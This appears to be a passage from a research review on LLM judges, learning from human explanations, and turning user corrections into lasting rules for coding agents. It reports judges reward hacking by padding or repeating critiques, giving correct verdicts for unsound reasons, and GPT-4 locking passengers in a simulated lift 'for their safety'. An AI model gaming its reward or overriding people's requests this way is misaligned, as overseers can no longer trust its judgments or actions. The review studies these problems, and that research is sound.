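The judge improved by one point, well within the margin of error of about two. Majority vote gained four points and nearly matched the judge. Agreement between them rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, and when they still differed, the judge was right only about 52% of the time. This is useful for a shop because anyone can check a count of votes, and with better principles the count is almost as accurate as the judge. In a separate comparison, rewritten principles did better than those that had only passed the filter, so the rewriting itself helped.

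ICAI+ did little to improve transfer. When two models both thought a principle applied, they favoured the same response 73% of the time, up from 72%. They agreed slightly less often than before on whether a principle applied, possibly because exceptions give a model more to interpret.

The decision trees are flow charts that software learned from the votes, and in theory they could have combined principles in a better way than counting. Clifford and colleagues prove that a single tree is badly suited to counting. A tree needs at least 32,768 ($2^{15}$) end points to reproduce a majority vote among 31 principles exactly, but only 63 to reproduce a priority order. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to apply a few principles in order and ignore the rest.

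### What a written reason could add

In these experiments, models guessed the reasons for people's choices. The exceptions in ICAI+ are also guesses, which the model infers from pairs where a principle predicted the wrong choice. An annotator's comment might supply both the exception and the priority directly. For example, "B is long, but this is about medication, so the warning matters more" ranks safety above brevity when the subject is medication.

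Legal theory has a precise account of what a stated reason adds to a decision. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out two models of precedent by the philosopher John Horty. In the result model, a past case consists of the facts on each side and the outcome. In the reason model, it also includes the facts that the court relied on. Suppose a reviewer chooses a response that gives the date first and mentions gift cards over one that opens with sympathy. The choice shows only that the two merits together outweigh sympathy. If the reviewer's stated reason is that the date comes first, then that merit alone outweighs it. In a new pair, one response gives the date first without mentioning gift cards, and the other opens with sympathy. The earlier choice settles this case in favor of the first response only if the reviewer's reason is included.

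This assumes that the reviewer meant the reason to count for that much, and the choice blindness experiments give some cause to doubt it. A hurried annotator who mentions only the date may not have considered whether the date would have been enough without the gift cards.

Researchers can also infer priorities from choices alone. Buyl and colleagues took pairs of responses where principles conflicted and counted how often each principle matched the annotator's choice. From these counts they gave each principle a weight, using the formula that reward models use to score responses. In a collection about harmlessness, rejecting cruelty ranked near the top and being helpful near the bottom, but no principle won every time. DeepSeek-V3 ranked 53% of the pairs of principles there in the opposite order from the human annotators, and GPT-4o 35%. In the other collection, the figures were 16% and 25%.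 A shop that lets a model judge combine the principles may therefore be replacing its reviewers' priorities with the model's.

A single ranking is a crude summary. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) asked people to choose between competing values in ten scenarios and found that their trade-offs depended on the scenario. Horty's theory allows for this. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that the theory's order of priority can be fixed or can depend on reasons that hold only in some situations. The comment about medication is one such reason.

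With a declared order, nobody has to write out every exception. *Formal Raising* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who asks where someone is. If protecting life ranks above telling the truth, lying is the better action, even though the rule about truth has no exception for attackers. The lie still counts as a violation, so a person reviewing the decision can see which rule it broke. If two actions violate the same rules to the same degree, the system reports that its rules don't settle the case. Majority vote could also report ties, but Clifford and colleagues' version picks A.

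An order of priority doesn't help if the terms in it are unclear. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which rank preventing harm to humans above obeying them but don't define harm. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there longer might do more harm than good.

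### Evidence from human reasons

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that human explanations help a model judge decide which criteria matter. The researchers trained judges on HelpSteer3 preference pairs, each with a person's explanation of one or two sentences. They gave the explanation to a copy of the model and trained the judge, without the explanation, to match the copy's word-by-word predictions. They trained other judges on the same pairs but rewarded them only for picking the right response.

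On new benchmarks, the larger judge trained with explanations scored 80.5% on general chat, against 74.1% for the one trained on verdicts alone. On questions where a judge must put facts above a persuasive style, the judge trained with explanations scored 79.2% and the other 71.8%. Explanations brought no benefit in maths, where correctness obviously comes first. One would expect this pattern if explanations teach a judge which criterion should take priority.

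However, the two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned. One learned by imitation, which gives a model guidance on every word, and the other from a reward, which gives it one number per judgment. A fairer control would have learned by imitating a copy that saw only the verdict. In another test, Hong and colleagues kept the training method the same but replaced the human explanations with lists of criteria written by Claude Opus 4.8. The lists were nearly eight times as long, yet the smaller judge averaged 77.7% with them and 79.0% with the human explanations. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two benchmarks.

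Hong and colleagues' judges learn priorities in their weights, so the result doesn't show that a written list would work better with priorities and exceptions taken from people's comments. Researchers could test this using the annotator comments in HelpSteer3. They could add the priorities and exceptions mentioned there to one list of principles, then check whether different model judges agree more often on new pairs and match more of people's choices.

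Some systems already keep part of this information. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026), a legal expert explains in writing why a model judge got a case wrong. Another model turns the comment into a general rule, and the system checks it for conflicts with existing rules. The system also saves the original case with the correct verdict and the expert's main reason, much as ripple-down rules keep a cornerstone case. If the general rule is too broad, the saved case still shows what the expert objected to.

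## Can a model learn to judge for the reasons people give?

Hong and colleagues' judges learned by imitating copies of themselves that had read a person's explanation. Researchers can also have a judge state its reasons and reward it when those reasons match the ones people gave. They do this with generative reward models, language models that write an assessment of two responses before choosing one. An ordinary reward model returns only a score, so there are no reasons to check.

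### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. Response A sympathises, then offers advice in bullet points. Response B explains the role of the amygdala in anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The reference explanation favours A for its empathy. A generative reward model also picks A, but does so because bullet points are easy to scan. If the sympathetic response had been a plain paragraph and the cold one a list, the same reasoning would have led to the wrong choice.

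Rewarding only the verdict does little to discourage flawed reasoning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast judging with maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer because there are so many possible answers. A judge has only two options, so it can guess correctly half the time. Among correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 pairs, they found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a small model built for judging. They counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, so a critique giving a good reason that no annotator mentioned would also count as flawed.

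A judge's reasons matter more when it is used to train another model. Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which matched people's choices on HelpSteer3 almost equally often (74.7% and 74.1%). They used each to train the same smaller chat model. The rewards rose steadily in both cases, but the chat model's benchmark scores improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. RRM-32B had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B for 40%. The scores probably diverged because a chat model learns to produce whatever its judge rewards, including unhelpful bullet points.

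### Scoring a list of reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba's Qwen team, measure how many of people's reasons a judge finds. They had GPT-5 split the HelpSteer3 annotators' explanations into atomic reasons and told it to keep only faults. This removed most praise, even when it was why someone preferred a response. They kept 1,000 examples with three to seven reasons each and checked 93 splits by hand.

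The judge then lists its own reasons, most important first, and gives its verdict. Another model compares the two lists and scores each human reason from 0 to 1, depending on how fully one of the judge's reasons covers it. The judge gets no credit for calling a response illogical without saying where. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so "B follows the instructions better" can't get credit for several separate points.

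Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $|H_k|$ is the number of human reasons in example $k$, and $S_k$ is the highest total score of any one-to-one matching.

In the advertising example, the annotators had four reasons. Suppose a judge finds all of them except the objection to A's hashtags, and gives this list:

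| Rank | Judge's reason | Matches a human reason? | Share matched so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A never names the product | Yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | B's emoji are appealing | No | 1/2 |
| 3 | A exceeds 100 characters | Yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | B drops "play in advance" | Yes | 3/4 |

If all three matches are complete, the judge recovers three of the four human reasons and its consistency is 0.75. For training, Wang, Liu and colleagues use average precision, which also depends on the order. It adds up the share matched so far at each rank where there is a match, then divides by the number of human reasons:

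$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{3}+\frac{3}{4}\right) \approx 0.60$$

Moving the emoji to the bottom would raise this to 0.75. Putting two irrelevant reasons ahead of all three matches would lower it to 0.36.

Irrelevant reasons at the end of the list carry no penalty, however, and Wang, Liu and colleagues did not limit the list's length during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried a similar incentive, rewarding a judge for the share of human points it recovered. The judge learned to write far too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse as its reward rose. They switched to F1, which also takes precision into account, but in long training runs the judge began repeating the same critique. They then told the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition.

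### Why the reward multiplies two scores

Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the average precision by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong. In the advertising example, the judge would score 0.60 for choosing B and 0 for choosing A. If the two scores were added instead, a judge that guessed the right verdict but gave none of the human reasons would still score 1.

The researchers also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons. Because correct verdicts earned no reward, the judge gave verdicts that didn't follow from its own reasoning, so it could list every fault in response A and still choose A.

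Wang, Wang and colleagues use a milder version, in which a correct verdict receives a reward of 1, plus a bonus if its critique is close enough to the human one. Their smaller judge averaged 61.6% across seven benchmarks without the bonus, 62.8% when wrong verdicts could also receive it, and 63.4% when only correct verdicts could. (The paper gives the last figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The differences are modest, but they support withholding credit for reasons when the verdict is wrong.

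This rule also discards some information. A judge that finds all four faults in the advertisements but decides that B's is the worst gets zero, the same as a judge that finds none and guesses wrong, even though the first identified the annotators' reasons and disagreed only about their priority.

### What the tests found

The best of the 19 models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the human-preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. The gap is unlikely to come from the model that did the matching, because replacing it with a stronger one barely changed the scores. None of the 19 is among today's leading models, which may do better.

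Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that has its own goals and behaves well during training so that developers won't change those goals. Nothing in these tests suggests that o3-mini was hiding a goal. Lai and colleagues call the problem "spurious correctness", which describes it better.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained judges on the HelpSteer3 reasons and compared them with judges rewarded only for verdicts. The table gives the share of human reasons that the judges recovered.

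| Test | Before training | Rewarded for verdicts only | Rewarded for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |

Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Such reasons almost disappeared in the judge trained with the combined reward. Both judges learned to pick the right response about equally well during training.

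The creative writing test used different annotators and a different kind of text. On that test, the combined reward prevented the decline but raised the original score by only about one point. Much of the 12-point gain on HelpSteer3 may therefore reflect the kinds of faults its annotators tend to mention.

The combined reward also improved the verdicts. On JudgeBench, which tests difficult judgments about knowledge and reasoning, the larger judge scored 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% with the verdict-only reward. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge is misled by style, the scores were 87.1% and 84.9%. The researchers also used both judges to train a chat model. The combined reward raised its creative writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. On hard prompts, the score rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, but the margins of error overlap.

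These comparisons don't show how much of the benefit came from the human reasons. The verdict-only reward is either 0 or 1, while the combined reward can take many values and so gives the judge more detailed guidance whatever the reasons contain. Scoring judges against model-written reasons for the same pairs would help separate this effect from that of the human reasons.

Wang, Wang and colleagues have some evidence, from a small sample, that the human content matters. They labelled 49 model-written critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro do the same. Gemini agreed with their labels 73% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 92% when it compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique. GPT-5 mini's agreement was 49% and 86%, respectively.

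### When models write the reasons

Few preference collections include human explanations. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs that Wang, Wang and colleagues used for training had them. Giving the bonus only on pairs with explanations did worse than giving no bonus, perhaps because the judge received conflicting signals. The team therefore trained another model to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs, and kept updating it as the judge's critiques changed. In a test where they withheld half of the HelpSteer3 critiques, this method worked about as well as using all of them.

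Lai and colleagues instead had Gemini 3 Pro write the missing explanations and merge the human explanations from HelpSteer3. Their judge earned a reward only if its verdict was correct and its reasons captured the main point of the reference explanation. After this training, it gave unsound reasons for 29% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 47% after verdict-only training. A chat model trained with this judge averaged 61.7% across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for one trained with the verdict-only judge.

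Lai and colleagues also looked at which measure of a judge best predicts the performance of the chat model it trains. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.95 when they counted only correct verdicts with sound reasons, and 0.37 when they counted all correct verdicts. But this comparison covers only about seven judges, and their verdict accuracy ranged from 73% to 76%, which left little variation to predict from.

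A further problem is that Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, marked other models against them and took the test itself. On one collection, it marked only 1.6% of its own correct verdicts as unsound, yet it agreed with people's choices less often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did (62.7% against 69.8%). Lai and colleagues accept that a choice can have several valid reasons, but they take the low failure rates of strong models as a sign that the reasons are mostly objective. Strong models may instead fail rarely because they give the kinds of reasons Gemini gives. The best models in Wang, Liu and colleagues' test recovered only about 40% of the points on human lists, though that test is harsher because it counts every point rather than the main one.

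*AutoRule* (2025) turns model-written reasoning into explicit rules. DeepSeek-R1 receives two responses, along with which one was preferred, and writes out reasoning to explain the preference. It then extracts rules from its reasoning on each pair and merges them across pairs into a list 1% or 2% as long as the original. During training, a smaller model checks every new response against every rule, and the share of rules the response satisfies is added to the ordinary reward. A developer can read these rules, unlike preferences stored in a judge's weights. But the formula counts every rule even when it doesn't apply, so a rule about complete code examples also affects the reward when someone asks for a poem.

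The chat model trained with these rules beat GPT-4 Turbo in 21.6% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 16.8% for the best alternative. The extracted rules may not account for all of this gain, because the researchers also told the checking model to pass a response only if it was concise. Without that instruction, the win rate was at most 16.5%. Rules drawn from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did somewhat better than rules drawn from the shorter justification it wrote afterwards (21.6% against 19.7%), possibly because the reasoning was more specific.

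Bad criteria can make a judge less accurate than having no criteria. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had models write checklists for judging pairs of responses, and GPT-5 graded the checklists. On 300 difficult pairs, a judge built on Qwen3-8B was right 61% of the time without a checklist, 75% with a good one and 49% with a bad one. GPT-5's grades took into account how well each checklist favoured the correct response, so these figures exaggerate what could be achieved without knowing the answer. They then trained the judge to recognise misleading checklists and ignore them. Averaged over four benchmarks, it scored 78.5%, against 74.7% for a judge trained without checklists.

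Even when the reasons are sound, learning to write them can lower a model's score. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained models on Chinese language tasks such as topic classification, using reasons from a larger model. Their smallest model scored 73.4% when it learned only the labels and 68.1% when it learned to give a label followed by a reason. Ordinary training averages the error over all the words, so it gives little weight to a one-word label followed by a hundred-word reason. Calculating the errors for the label and the reason separately raised the score to 77.0%.

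### Checking reasons without a human answer key

Matching a judge's reasons to a reference list assumes the annotators' reasons are sound, and it penalises the judge for finding a real fault that they missed. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a judge's explanation as a "decision certificate", an argument that has to support the verdict, and gives it three scores between 0 and 1.

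For soundness, a model splits the explanation into claims and checks whether the responses support them. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it rests on. For coverage, another model lists up to six important differences between the responses without seeing the explanation, and the method measures how many of them the explanation addresses. The score for decision support measures how firmly the verified claims favour the verdict. The overall score is the geometric mean:

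$$Q = (S_{\text{sound}} \times S_{\text{cover}} \times S_{\text{support}})^{1/3}$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of about 0.42, while their ordinary average is 0.60. A judge can't make up for an unsupported verdict by listing many true but irrelevant facts.

The support score counts anything the explanation leaves out against the judge's choice. For general questions, correctness has a weight of 30%, and following instructions, completeness and clarity share the other 70%. Suppose a judge prefers A and shows only that B gives the wrong refund date. Correctness then counts for A and everything else counts for B. The balance is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, which converts to a support score of 0.30 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the judge added that the responses are otherwise equal, the score would rise to 0.65. A reviewer might reasonably think the wrong date settles the matter,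 and a person's explanation could have supplied that priority, but the method uses fixed weights.

Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each pair of responses and trained judges to prefer the better-scoring ones. When all eight had the correct verdict, they could still train on the difference between the best and worst explanations. This raised the Qwen3-8B judge's score from 73.5% with verdict-only training to 76.2% on RM-Bench, and from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench test was stricter than usual because the judge had to be right with the responses in either order. The judge's reasons also became more like human ones, though their similarity to the HelpSteer3 lists was still low, rising from 0.22 to 0.26. The method used none of those lists in training, so some of what people notice can be learned without their explanations.

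### Training on the feedback itself

Another approach skips extracting reasons. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) gave a language model its own response and a person's written feedback, and had it write several revisions. They chose the revision that incorporated the most feedback and fine-tuned the model on it. In the refund example, the model would rewrite response A without the declaration of care and then learn to produce the new version directly. On summarisation, combining written feedback with preference pairs worked better than using either alone.

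This avoids the risk of losing part of a comment's meaning when it is turned into a rule or a list. The model receives the reviewer's exact words, including the instruction to put the date before the exception. But the shop has no rule to read, limit to refunds or delete. If the model misunderstands "grandstands", that mistake goes into its weights along with everything else it learns.

Later work reduces how much feedback people have to write. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) trains a small model to identify desirable behaviour in attempts to follow instructions, and another model then learns to imitate that behaviour. Hong and colleagues' judges also learned from people's unprocessed explanations, but they learned to judge responses rather than write them.

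Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a judge trained on human critiques writes more useful feedback. The judge criticised a small model's answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro revised them, told to change only what the critiques called for. The revised programs passed 87.2% of a set of coding tests, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from a verdict-only judge. In maths the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. The small model's original answers scored 77.1% in coding and 62.9% in maths, but some of the improvement must come from Gemini, which is much more capable. The differences between the two judges are better evidence, because Gemini revised the answers in both cases.

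### Does a judge use the reasons it gives?

A judge can list the same reasons as people and still choose on other grounds. Wang, Liu and colleagues have their judge write its reasons before its verdict, so the reasons could influence the choice. But the judge might also pick a response before it starts writing and then list reasons that fit. The experiment that rewarded only reasons shows that a model can learn to write reasons that match people's while its verdict doesn't follow from them. Multiplying the scores for reasons and verdict requires the judge to get both right, but doesn't require it to base the verdict on the reasons.

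Sun and colleagues edited a response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point, then checked whether the judge's explanation changed with it. After their training, a judge built on Llama 3.1 updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. This is good evidence that the judge bases its explanations on the responses instead of giving stock reasons. It doesn't show that the explanation determines the verdict, and Sun and colleagues say they haven't established that the explanations reflect how the model decides.

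Two further experiments would help answer this question. If a judge's written reason for rejecting the first advertisement is that it exceeds 100 characters, researchers could shorten the advertisement and check whether the judge's preference weakens, which would show whether length affects its verdict. They could also leave the advertisement unchanged, edit the written reason to say that the length is fine, and have the judge continue from there to a verdict. If the verdict never changed, the written reason would probably have no effect on it.

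## How does one person's correction become a lasting preference?

A judge trained on thousands of explanations learns what annotators in general care about. But someone who corrects a coding assistant wants it to behave differently for them next time, without anyone retraining it.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns such corrections into lasting rules for coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. In one example, a program retries a failed connection once, and a comment in the code explains this workaround: "Retry once because the legacy proxy closes idle connections." The user tells the agent, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed."

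### Four decisions about one correction

The system has to decide whether the correction should persist after the current task. The words "in this project" suggest that it should, whereas "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" applies only until the agent finishes reorganising the code. If someone who usually wants short answers asks the agent to "be detailed this time", the old preference still stands, but "from now on, be more detailed" replaces it. TellOnce stores only lasting requests.

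TellOnce also has to decide where the rule applies. If the user hadn't said "in this project", they could have meant one file, one project or all their code. When TellOnce can't determine the scope, it stores no rule, and the user may have to repeat the correction. Guessing instead could change work that the user was happy with.

Exceptions are harder because people seldom state them. Most programmers would accept a reworded comment and would expect the comment to be deleted if the workaround was. Zhou and colleagues' version of the rule allows rewording and treats a missing explanation as a violation only if the workaround is still there. TellOnce requires every rule to rest on exact quotations from the user, but this user said nothing about rewording, so allowing it is still an inference, though a sensible one.

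The last decision is how the correction affects earlier rules. Suppose the rule store already contains "delete unnecessary comments", and the new correction limits that rule in only one project. If the system just added the correction to a list, the agent would have to reconcile the two rules every time. TellOnce compares the correction with the existing rules and can keep, revise, replace or add to them. It removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it.

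### Storing feedback with its context

Early systems avoided most of these decisions. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) stores each piece of feedback with the question that prompted it. For example, a user asks GPT-3 for a word similar to "good", gets "wood", which sounds similar, and explains that "similar to" refers to meaning. When a later question is close enough to the stored one, the system adds the old feedback to the prompt, so a request for a word similar to "surprised" produces "amazed". GPT-3 also states its interpretation of each question, so users can correct it without knowing the right answer.

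On questions about words, this memory raised the share that GPT-3 interpreted correctly from 37% to 98%. Filling every prompt with as much recent feedback as would fit reached only 80%. The users were simulated. The questions were of five types, so similar questions nearly always needed the same correction. Retrieving feedback by similarity worked less well on moral questions, where the score rose from 34% to 45%. In one case, a person was pleased to see on Instagram that a former girlfriend was less pretty than before. The system retrieved feedback about looking at someone's social media, but the issue was judging people by their appearance.

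*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, which infers preferences from users' edits, so users don't have to explain them. A model compares each draft with the user's edited version and writes down a preference that would account for the changes, such as "bullet points". CIPHER saves this description with an embedding of the document. For a new document, it can retrieve the preferences inferred from the five most similar earlier documents and merge them. The user can read and change the descriptions.

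Gao and colleagues measured how many words or parts of words the user had to insert, delete or replace over 200 documents. CIPHER reduced this by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. They also tried two ways of inferring a single preference for all documents, regardless of context. For summaries, these led to 20% and 35% more editing than learning nothing.

GPT-4 played the user in these tests, and the researchers gave it a different preference for each type of document, so context was bound to matter. The evidence from people is limited to seven evaluators, who compared 15 pairs of summaries. The majority preferred CIPHER to the best alternative in 11 of them. CIPHER also has to guess the reason for each edit, much as Findeis and colleagues' method guesses the reasons for choices.

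### When feedback spreads too far

A user who writes "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" has said when the rule applies, but a model may still drop emojis from messages to friends. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found in *RLVF* that putting such feedback in a prompt often changed responses to unrelated requests. To fix this, their method, C3PO, trains the model on examples of where the feedback does and doesn't apply.

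One piece of feedback asks for only code, with no explanation, in answer to specific Python questions. GPT-4 writes requests to which this applies, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python." It also writes near misses, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" A third set contains unrelated requests, for instance about the date of the Haitian revolution. The model answers all of them, then revises only the answers to which the feedback applies. Further training reduces

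$$L = L_{\text{revise}}(\text{applies}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{keep}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{keep}}(\text{near miss})$$

$L_{\text{revise}}$ falls as the model favours its revised answers more strongly over its original ones. $L_{\text{keep}}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to give its original answers. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how strongly training preserves other behaviour.

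Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on a small model, Mistral 7B. The middle column of the table shows how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, with 1 as the maximum. The last column shows the size of the change where the feedback didn't apply, which should be close to 0.

| Method | Where it applied | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
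| Same, but the model first reasons about relevance | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training only on cases where it applies | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Reasoning about relevance made the model more cautious about following the feedback everywhere, including where it should have followed it. C3PO was much better at separating requests where the feedback applied from those where it didn't. But GPT-4 decided where each piece of feedback applied, and the test requests came from the same categories as the training ones. The experiment therefore shows that training can keep a rule within GPT-4's idea of its scope, which may differ from the user's. Each correction also needs its own training run, although the researchers could add together the weight changes for two corrections with almost no loss in the ten pairs they tried.

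Many assistants still supply remembered preferences as text, and much stronger models still apply them where they don't belong. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models profiles of users who liked things such as jokes, emojis or the nickname "Rambo", then had the models write formal messages for these users, for example to a bank's loan officer. GPT-5.2 used 41% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro used 86%, although every model could recall all the preferences when asked. An instruction to use only suitable preferences cut these figures to 22% and 13%, with little loss of the suitable ones. A better prompt evidently solves much of the problem when the context is as clear as a loan application.

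It helps less when the context is subtler. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) kept the preference and the request the same and changed only the situation. One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. In one version the user can afford that coffee, and in the other the user has only enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply from a list of four both times. But when it wrote its own reply to the second version, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

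Across eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, the preference influenced both written answers in 71% to 92% of pairs, and both answers suited their situations in only 4% to 18%. A model judged the answers and counted even implicit influence as use, so some failures may be mild. A stricter prompt reduced mistakes when models chose from a list, but they still tended to apply the preference in both situations when they wrote their own answers.

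An assistant can also apply a preference to unrelated subjects. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user who refuses to see tribute acts is choosing a restaurant for their parents' anniversary. The assistant recommends the "original" restaurant and compares this to the user's rule about concerts. Extracted programs can fail in the same way, as when Roy Choudhury and colleagues' system applied a rule about one group of cancer drugs to another.

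One approach is to select preferences separately for each request. *PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a model write 186,253 reasons why particular responses suited particular users, then condensed them into 13 general factors, such as whether a response respects the user's practical constraints. Choosing the relevant factors for each request worked better than supplying a fixed set. But the reasons came from a model rather than from the users, and factors this general wouldn't preserve a comment about an old proxy.

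### Recalling a rule and following it

An agent may not follow a rule even when the rule clearly applies and is in its context. Zhou and colleagues studied this using records of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction from the user. They made 19 test tasks from these cases, with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files before finishing. They removed the relevant preference from each task and built the agents' memories only from the other 123 cases.

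Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions. One condition used Mem0, an existing memory system that retrieves stored text related to the task.

| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories from Mem0 | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit criteria, plus a checker | 70.1% |

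With every rule in the prompt, agents still failed 45% of the checks. Some acknowledged a rule or repeated it in their plans, then finished the task without following it. Others treated it as less important than getting the code to work. Selecting the relevant rules didn't help, probably because 29 rules are few enough to read at once. OpenAI's figures also suggest that following preferences is harder than recalling facts. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that ChatGPT scored 82.8% on factual recall and 71.3% on following preferences in 2026, though the tests may differ in difficulty.

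The percentages in the table cover one person's most persistent complaints, because the researchers kept only preferences that had repeatedly caused trouble. Agents would probably do better on a user's milder requests. The gap between Mem0 and the plain rules also partly reflects human work, since people had curated the rules by hand while Mem0 processed the records automatically. The last condition both gave each rule explicit criteria and checked the agent's behaviour against them, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

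### Turning a rule into a check

TellOnce automatically turns corrections into checks. A few rules, such as a word limit, become short programs. Rules that depend on meaning become instructions for a language model checker. If a rule is clear but TellOnce can't produce a reliable check, the agent still receives the rule as advice. TellOnce leaves ambiguous rules inactive.

Before using a check, TellOnce generates three to nine test cases, including some that follow the rule, some that break it and some to which it doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers, and judges whether the check preserves the rule's meaning. The check then runs on every case. If any result is wrong, TellOnce revises the check, for up to three rounds. This catches checks that don't match the rule as written, but not rules that misstate what the user wanted.

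For the workaround comment, the checker needs the text from before and after the edit. It can reach four results:

- The agent followed the rule if the new comment reads "Legacy proxy drops idle connections; retry once."
- It broke the rule if the code still retries but the explanation has gone.
- The rule doesn't apply if the edit was in another project.
- The result is unknown if there is no record of the earlier comment.

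When a check fails, the agent is told what was wrong and can attempt a repair, up to three times per user message. It can also appeal a judgment by supplying evidence. An unknown result doesn't trigger a repair. The user's current instructions take precedence over stored rules, so a user can ask the agent to remove the comments just this once.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the steps separately and found that the system was better at deciding whether an instruction should last than at recording exactly what it meant. Of 120 instructions that should have become lasting rules, the system stored 113. It rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task, and deferred all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It captured the behaviour, scope and triggering condition faithfully for 105 of the 120. In 16 tests with real corrections to existing rules, the system chose the right kind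 of update 15 times, and in 13 of those it also picked the right rule to change.

Many rules can't be checked. In a test with 31 rules, the available evidence wasn't enough to tell whether an agent had followed 19 of them, and TellOnce correctly produced no check for these. It produced fully validated checks for eight of the other 12. The remaining rules would reach the agent only as advice, and in the earlier experiment, agents given rules as advice passed little more than half of the checks. The system also missed more of the relevant rules as its store grew, selecting 93% of them with 47 rules stored and 80% with 497.

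### Does the correction carry over to new tasks?

Zhou and colleagues ran their main tests on ClawArena, in which agents work with files and information that change during the task, and on group travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena. Three simulated users with hidden preferences corrected the agents during a learning period. The researchers then froze each system's memory and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections.

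The table shows how often a response broke at least one applicable preference. PGMem was the best of the other memory systems. The fourth column gives the results when agents received the relevant TellOnce rules as text, without any checking.

| Test and model | No memory | PGMem | Rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
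| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

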